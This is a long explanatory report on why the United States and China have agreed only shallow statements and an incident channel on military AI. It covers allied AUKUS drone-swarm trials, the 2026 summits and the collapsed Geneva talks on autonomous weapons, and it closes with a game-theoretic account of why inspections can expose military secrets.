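# Why rival states rarely cooperate deeply on military AI, and how this affects technical experts' willingness to take part

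## What would deep cooperation on military AI involve, and who would take part?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from weapons that pick their own targets to software that schedules engine repairs. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, have agreed on a few broad principles for its military use, including that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country shows the other how it tests military AI systems, gives the other's inspectors access to them, or sends its engineers to work with the other's. Close allies do much of this, so the technology alone doesn't prevent it.

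### Military AI and dual use

Much of military AI does not involve firing weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and office support. They also note that states define "military" differently. Some armies police borders, fight organised crime or provide flood relief, while others are limited to warfare, so the same surveillance drone could count as military AI in one country but not in another.

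Allies already cooperate on AI for intelligence analysis. At an exercise in July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried algorithms that Australia, Britain and the United States had developed together. The software analysed sound from sonobuoys, which are floating microphones used to detect submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence, it let crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone.

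Autonomous weapons are commonly described as systems that, once switched on, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* gives the example of air defence systems that can detect, track and intercept a threat on their own. States still disagree over the definition's wording. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, since looser wording might include guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some weapons.

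Nuclear command is the chain of people and machines through which a state decides on and orders a nuclear strike. AI could enter this chain well before the launch order. A program that searched radar and satellite data for signs of incoming missiles would not launch weapons itself, but a president might act on its output. The first version of a US declaration on military AI, which Firstpost covered in February 2023, accounted for this by including actions important to informing a decision about nuclear weapons as well as those that carry it out.

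Most AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Image recognition is one example. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, which Bill Gates had set up in 1998, introduced the deep residual network. Adding layers to a neural network ought to let it pick out subtler patterns, but very deep networks were hard to train. The team built a shortcut around each small group of layers. The layers learn only a correction, F(x), to their input x, and the group passes on x + F(x). Learning a correction was much easier than learning a whole new description of the image. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the network as a great advance for the field.

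The same formula applies to medical and military uses. A network learns what to look for from labelled examples, so a hospital that trains it on scans gets a tumour detector and an army that trains it on armoured vehicles gets a target spotter. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, looked at how AI could draw information from images and perhaps assist in targeting, as a former US official recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Because the method is public, an army has most reason to guard its own pictures, its test results and the way the software connects to a weapon. A civilian researcher who improves the method has probably improved the target spotter too, whether or not they meant to.

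### Five depths of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which parties pursue a shared goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they meant to steer AI towards good uses, without starting any joint effort to do so. Their example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. They acknowledge that scholars do not agree on these terms.

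Deep cooperation requires states to share technical information, allow monitoring or accept limits that others can check. These demands are easiest to see by comparing five levels of cooperation, from a shared statement, the least demanding, to monitored limits, the most demanding.

A shared statement requires the least from states, because they exchange only a text. Under the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. Diplomats and lawyers can write such a statement without engineers, though an engineer might stop them from promising something that no test could confirm.

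A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step short of arms limits that is meant to reduce misunderstanding. Officers and diplomats can run it, using it to give their side's account of an event, such as where a drone was, what it hit, and that nobody ordered it to. But the other side may not believe them. In unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts role-played a scenario in which a faulty algorithm causes one invented country's weapon to hit another's aircraft and kill the pilot. A participant told DefenseScoop that the group quickly saw that each side would assume intent in a tense moment, and that the weapon's owner could not prove an accident without having done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand.

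The third rung is an exchange of test methods. Each side explains how it measures failure, under what conditions, and what result would keep a system out of service, but shares neither the systems nor their scores. The same unofficial group drafted guidelines for this and tried to add standards for investigating accidents, assuming that neither country would let the other's government lead the inquiry. Test engineers and statisticians have to do much of this work, though how much depends on how the protocols are written. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols suit governments especially well when they specify outcomes and leave the procedures open, which also makes them less technical.

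In joint testing, people from two countries test the same system. The countries share the model, or at least access to it, along with test data and raw results, including the failures. This work needs both machine-learning engineers and soldiers who know what conditions the system will face in the field.

The deepest form of cooperation is a monitored limit, in which each side accepts a ceiling and lets the other check its compliance. For AI, the ceiling might apply to the computing power used to train a model, in which case inspectors would need to know where the data centres are and what hardware they hold. Bucknall and colleagues note that inspectors might also learn about the security systems. The Open Skies Treaty limited this kind of leakage. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the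 country being observed could inspect the aircraft before takeoff. An AI version would need chip designers, cryptographers and inspectors who are hard to fool.

The ladder ranks forms of cooperation by how much a state must concede to a rival, which doesn't always match how much information the state reveals. A carefully designed inspection could well reveal less than a joint test. The need for engineers follows the ladder more closely. Diplomats and officers can manage a statement or a hotline largely without them, but comparing test methods, testing a system jointly or checking a limit on computing requires people who understand the technology.

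### How deep allies go

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, shows what states will share when they trust each other. Its first pillar is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers advanced military technology, including AI. In March 2026, troops from the three countries took drone swarms to Salisbury Plain in southern England for three weeks as part of the British-hosted Army Warfighting Experiment.

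They spent two weeks preparing and the third flying missions, in almost constant rain. An operator assigned an area of interest and launched up to six drones. The drones divided the area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images of possible targets in woodland. The AI models improved each time the operators identified and confirmed what the drones had found. One Australian operator called the software "pretty simple", in an account the Australian Department of Defence (2026) published that June.

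The three armies shared much more than pictures. When British drones gathered intelligence, a British server passed it straight to American and Australian servers, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). The partners shared training data, the labelled images from which the models learn to tell a friendly vehicle from a hostile one, and soldiers added many of those images by hand. The partners also worked on common rules for what a swarm may and may not do. They swapped the models too, so each army could run target-finding software that another had trained. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, said that partners could retrain a model in the field and quickly exchange it through common standards.

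The partners took several years to reach this point. The first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, held in April 2023 at Upavon, also in Wiltshire, involved more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* describes joint teams that built machine-learning models, tested them, flew them on different national drones and retrained them to recognise new targets. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) listed retraining in flight as one of several world firsts. That December, Dstl (2023), the British defence laboratory, announced that its algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft.

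Joint testing of military AI seems to rely on technical experts. For a 2024 trial, the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* lists the British and Australian defence laboratories, seven American bodies (including the Army and Air Force research laboratories) and five companies, but no diplomats.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the governments' own publicity, so it should be read with caution. The British and Australian accounts of the 2026 experiment don't say how often the swarm identified a target correctly. The trials continue, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported a demonstration of crewed and autonomous systems off Southern California in October 2026. But *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that a successful experiment does not by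 itself give soldiers anything they can use. The trials are strong evidence of how far allies will open their systems to each other, but much weaker evidence of what the systems can do in a war.

The AUKUS trials also don't involve monitored limits, the deepest level of cooperation. Such limits would be odd between allies, who test together because each wants the other's systems to work. States seek limits on countries whose systems they fear, so AUKUS offers no guide to monitored limits, and arms control offers better precedents.

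### Officials, private experts and engineers

Talks between rival states can include people outside government. Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments, and track 2 is dialogue among non-governmental experts. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, with officials attending in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives as a track 1.5 example a US-China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and officers, along with think-tank staff. Its track 2 example is the unofficial contact between Israelis and Palestinians that grew into the 1993 Oslo Accords. Two tracks can also run at the same time, as in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI while an unofficial group from the two countries met in Thailand.

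Track 2 is attractive because nobody has to take responsibility for the result. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in the dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". The drawback is that participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Private experts can draft a test guideline, as the group in Thailand was doing, but they cannot put a state's drone on a test range or open its data centres.

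It also matters which private experts take part. A policy expert knows treaties, military doctrine and how ministries reach decisions. A technical expert builds, tests or studies AI systems. Some people don't fit neatly into either group, such as Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center before he joined the track 2 talks. Still, the two kinds of expert notice different problems in the same statement. At one session a Chinese official suggested, perhaps as a joke, that weapons should be 75% safe, and the Americans were appalled at a one-in-four risk of an accident. That disagreement was about policy, but an engineer would also want to know whether the 75% referred to flights, shots or hours, and whether anyone had measured it in bad weather.

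Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, write that most participants in recent track 2 dialogues on AI are foreign policy and military professionals, and that technical experts and people from industry play a very limited role. They give no head count. They argue that the imbalance narrows the talks to geopolitics, and that scientists could turn them towards safety benchmarks and testing protocols, which belong to the third rung of the ladder.

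One explanation for the scientists' absence is that security concerns keep cooperation between rivals shallow, and shallow cooperation keeps technical experts away. A government that shares methods or admits inspectors may spread the knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI (proliferation) or reveal how capable its own systems are. Either part of this explanation could be true without the other. Governments might hold back for reasons that have little to do with secrets. And an engineer may be absent from a meeting about principles because nobody there needed one, rather than because the engineer weighed the risks and declined an invitation.

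## What have rival states agreed on military AI so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. An American official has also described a broader understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. These steps are all shared statements or hotlines, the two shallowest forms of cooperation. Multilateral texts have many more signatures but involve no deeper cooperation, and the United States has recently turned against the kind of text it used to support.

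### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva talks of May 2024 ended with no joint statement and no date for a second round. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. Ryan Hass, a China specialist who served in the Obama White House, called the meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said diplomats had not prepared for it, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome.

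Hass had left government well before 2024, so this is an informed outsider's account. But it fits the public complaints, since one delegation had come to discuss dangerous uses of AI and the other to discuss trade restrictions. He blames poor preparation and doesn't mention secrecy. He recommends settling the agenda before the meeting, and he thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the topics that worried both governments most.

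Six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the nuclear point in their published accounts of the meeting, making it their firmest agreement on military AI. It is also very narrow, because it covers the decision itself but not the software that informs it. The first version of the 2023 US declaration had covered that software too. Under the Lima statement, a president could still order a launch because an AI system had falsely warned of incoming missiles.

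It isn't clear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear statement in Lima. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the talks with producing the statement. That is hard to reconcile with Hass's description, though officials may have kept working on the idea after a bad first meeting. Private experts from the two countries had also been discussing the idea for years.

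The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. After President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three main achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm this timetable.

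An agreement to talk ranks below even the lowest level of commitment, because the parties have not yet settled on a text. Bessent's stated aim of keeping a dangerous model from terrorists also left out the two countries' own armed forces. Both governments can share that aim without accepting any restraint on their own weapons.

Chinese scholars proposed more ambitious agendas that month, though none of their ideas was official policy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted to extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed methods for assessing risk. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to rule out. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested that they exchange incident reports and methods for model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.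 She insisted on reciprocity and warned that China would not accept assessment rules written by the United States alone. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow technical exchanges and exercises run jointly or in parallel. Several of these ideas would reach the third rung, the exchange of test methods, and a joint exercise might go further.

### The Washington summit

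The dialogue was given a name and a date when Xi visited Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Economic officials handled much of the preparation. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent worked on the incident channel at meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

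Each government published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the lists' passages on AI side by side, and they match almost word for word. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, a "next exchange" and a bilateral channel for incidents.

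The American and Chinese accounts differ only slightly. According to the White House, the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", so a session in October would have fit only the American wording.

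They also used different names for the technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses SI for AI in general, while researchers normally use superintelligence for systems far more capable than people. By the researchers' definition, a drone that shot at the wrong aircraft because of a simple software fault would be an AI incident but not an SI incident.

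The channel is a confidence-building measure and belongs on the second rung. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later these questions were still open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Staffing matters because a battlefield accident needs a reply from officers who can find out what the weapon did, and a treasury official would first have to find those officers.

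The channel may not be meant for battlefield accidents. Under a separate item on the Chinese list, the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list did not connect the memorandum to AI, which the Chinese military has been reluctant to discuss. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit and called the Chinese statement light on details. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more positive in the same report. He saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make a stable relationship last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

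### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had been reluctant at the September summit to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

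Such an exchange would be the first official step onto the third rung. But Bessent was saying what he expected to happen, and he was talking about advanced models in general. A rival that learned how a laboratory tests whether a chatbot helps people write malware would not learn how an army decides that a target-finding system is safe to use.

Bessent announced something different after the meeting, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives two more versions from the same interview. In one, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the other, the two countries rule out launching any "major military operation" unless a human takes part.

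These versions differ widely in what they cover. A rule for any military decision would cover an air defence gun that fires at an incoming rocket on its own. A rule for launching major operations would not cover that gun or nearly any other autonomous weapon, since armies do not start wars or offensives without a human order. Bessent also did not explain what being "involved" requires. It could mean approving each target or just switching the system on.

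The Chinese accounts support only a much vaguer agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither that report nor the agency's longer Chinese-language one, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentioned military decisions. In the longer report, Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm goods and energy as an area for cooperation. Both reports recorded an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

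China may well have accepted what Bessent described, since governments often leave things out of their summaries and the principle is close to what Xi said about human control. But both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, whereas the Shenzhen understanding rests on an American official's interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work, so for now it is best treated as a reported statement of principle.

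It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither of Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen mentions a session, and neither government appears to have announced a session or a result since. Officials may have met on the sidelines of the summit without publicity, but they have not published any test method, definition or list of incidents.

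### Summits and votes

Beyond the bilateral talks, states have discussed broad principles mainly at REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

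Signatories of the Spanish document affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons, supported testing and training, and agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI where their national security allowed. That exception would have let a government withhold anything it considered sensitive, so fear of exposing secrets can't easily explain a refusal to sign. The change of president in Washington in January 2025 probably explains the American reversal better.

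American votes at the United Nations changed in the same way. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but votes on them show where governments stand. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. A year later the Assembly called for further consultations on autonomous weapons in resolution 79/62, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. It also adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI more broadly, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. Russia opposed both. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the next resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

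Russian and Chinese diplomats also discussed military AI in Beijing in early 2024. The Russian foreign ministry said that they exchanged views on doctrine, which counts as coordination, and that the two countries' approaches were close. The 2023 vote suggests that those approaches are not identical.

China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it classed a weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without human intervention at any stage, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that could be switched off would therefore fall outside such a ban.

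### The Geneva review conference

The most important recent test came under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. They had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years before their November 2026 review conference in Geneva.

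Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks ran through the last night and broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

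Accounts differ over who was responsible. JURIST blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays Guardian reporting, attribute the final blockage to Russia. These accounts are compatible, since the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty and Russia's objections alone would have been enough to block agreement.

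Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Neither country's reported case depended on protecting technical information. Their governments may have worried privately about secrets, but in public they defended their freedom to build and use the weapons.

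The conference settled for a weaker mandate. A group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward". That description is fair, because the group now has a text to produce and a set period for the work. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The consensus rule also still applies, so the countries that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block the draft.

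Even a binding treaty might not involve deep cooperation. The convention has no inspection body, and states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons without creating one. They would then be legally bound by the rules but would largely have to trust one another to comply.

### Definitions, data, monitoring and penalties

The commitments on military AI contain very few of the provisions in New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026. New START defined the missiles and launchers it limited, required the two countries to exchange data on them twice a year, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. It set no fine for cheating, but if one country cheated, the other could withdraw and build more weapons.

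| Commitment | Definitions | Data exchange | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima nuclear statement, 2024 | None | None | None | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | "Incident" left undefined | Warnings, with no published format | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | "Involved" and "major" left undefined | None | None | None |
| REAIM documents, 2023–2026 | No agreed list of systems | Voluntary, on national oversight (2026 document) | None | None |
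| General Assembly resolutions, 2023–2025 | None binding | States' written views | None | None |
| Weapons convention mandate, 2026 | Still to negotiate | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The most basic gap is the lack of definitions, because inspectors cannot check a rule until they know what would break it. Suppose an operator sends out a swarm of drones, the drones find twenty possible targets, and the operator approves all twenty with one tap after looking at the screen for three seconds. A human was involved, but whether the human controlled the attack depends on how much the operator could see, how often the software is wrong, and how much time the operator had to notice a mistake. Officials could write these factors into a rule, but they would need engineers to measure them, and no commitment so far has required the United States and China to do that work together.

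## Why is it hard to check limits on military AI without exposing secrets?

Suppose the United States and China agreed on what human control means and promised not to field drones that attack without it. Each would want to check that the other was complying, and might have to inspect the drones, their software or the data centres where engineers train it. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a drone obeys the rule may also see how to defeat the drone. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses to a rival.

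*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses the trade-off between checking limits and protecting secrets to explain why states so often refuse inspections. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Two rivals that both build more weapons can end up poorer and no stronger relative to each other, so they should prefer a deal. The usual explanation for why they rarely make one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but this is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

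### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states, A and B. B might build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent it. In each period, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to invest in the weapon, which costs money and might not work. A can also start a conflict, which in the model covers war, sanctions and A's own arms build-up. Under an arms control deal, B agrees not to invest and A gives B better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, the better terms end.

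In the simplest deal, B admits no inspectors, and A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τc(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the weapon | 0.2 |
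| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects an investment while B is closed to inspectors | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| WnB | B's expected value from conflict once it has the weapon | 5 |
| VpB | B's expected value if A catches it and the deal ends | 1 |
| VpA | A's expected value if the deal ends | 7 |
| S | Surplus from the deal: 1/(1−δ) − VpA − VpB | 2 |

The surplus is the value the two states would lose to arming and conflict without a deal. Everything they are disputing is worth 1 per period, or 1/(1−δ) = 10 over time. Without a deal they would get 7 and 1, so the surplus is 2, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for compliance.

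The left side of the condition is what B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if the weapon works, because B then reveals it to bargain for more, or if the weapon doesn't work yet but A detects the attempt. The right side is what B can expect to gain, which is the advantage of having the weapon multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost of investing.

With these numbers, B gains 0.62 from cheating. If A has a 10% chance of detecting an investment, B's expected loss is 0.504, so B cheats and the deal fails. If A has a 30% chance, the loss rises to 0.792 and the deal holds. The deal holds once A's chance of detection exceeds about 18%, so A's spies don't have to be especially good.

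A needs better detection when B can arm quickly. If B's chance of success in each period doubles to 0.4 and nothing else changes, A must detect about 57% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman add that dual-use technology makes detection harder. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks different from a civilian ship.

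They assume that a state with a new weapon will show it off to gain bargaining power. That assumption fits software poorly, because a state might keep an AI system secret if the system works only while the rival is unprepared for it. A would then have to rely even more on catching B in the act.

### How inspections can destroy a deal

If spies and satellites aren't enough, B can open up to inspectors, which raises the chance of detection from τc to τo. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned nothing else of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would risk nothing by signing, because it would know at once if B began to arm and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal.

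Inspectors usually do learn other things, so a deal with inspections must meet a further condition:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1−λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

WoA is A's expected value from conflict while B is open to inspection. VcB, which is 1 in the example, is what B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out and its weapon doesn't work. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. A can use what its inspectors have learned to attack B or build better weapons against it, and B can shut the inspectors out and start arming openly. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, and the right side is the total value available. If the left side is larger, no division of the disputed issues can satisfy both states.

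Suppose that without inspectors, state A would detect only 10% of its rival's investments in military AI, so a deal would fail. Inspections would raise the detection rate to 90%, but the outcome would then depend on what else the inspectors learn.

| | Inspectors learn little else | Inspectors learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| A's value from conflict (WoA) | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| B's value from conflict (WoB) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
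| B's expected loss from secret cheating | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| B's expected gain from secret cheating | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Combined value of abandoning the deal (limit 10) | 9.27 | 10.17 |
| Result | Deal holds | Deal fails |

Inspections deter secret cheating whether or not inspectors learn a lot. But when they do, A does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses to admit inspectors. With these numbers, the deal fails once conflict with a B that is open to inspection is worth more than about 8.3 to A.

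A single discovery about a military AI system could be very valuable to a rival. If inspectors checking a drone's approval software learned that the drone loses sight of vehicles under a certain kind of netting, their army could buy that netting to hide its own vehicles. The inspected state could offer more limited access, but that helps only if some level of access is enough to catch cheating without exposing the state's secrets.

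### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether a request from inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

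Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspectors. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain opposed them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help protect France from Germany, and France might have stopped believing the promise if inspectors had revealed the shortages. A government can therefore want to hide how weak its forces are as well as how strong they are.

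The Cold War talks on medium-range missiles come closest to a test of the theory, because the inspection plan changed while the weapons stayed much the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and nearly anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors needed such a device because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

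The Soviet leadership had also changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his Politburo concluded that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. It is hard to tell how much the sensor contributed to the agreement and how much the new leaders did.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The settings differ in period, weapons and countries, which makes it less likely that the trade-off was peculiar to one rivalry. But three chosen settings can't show how often it blocks agreements, or how often states reject limits for other reasons. The internal records are the most persuasive evidence, because officials describing the problem in private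 had less need for a respectable excuse.

None of the three settings involved AI. The United States and China have not yet negotiated publicly over AI inspections, so nobody has seen such talks fail for this reason.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

The trade-off between checking limits and protecting secrets is harsher for some technologies than for others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look is more likely to reveal information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

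Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why many states have accepted nuclear inspections.

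One study of 24 weapons technologies describes a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and which are highly integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. It includes cyber weapons, modern drones and, since about 1970, space technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed several times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

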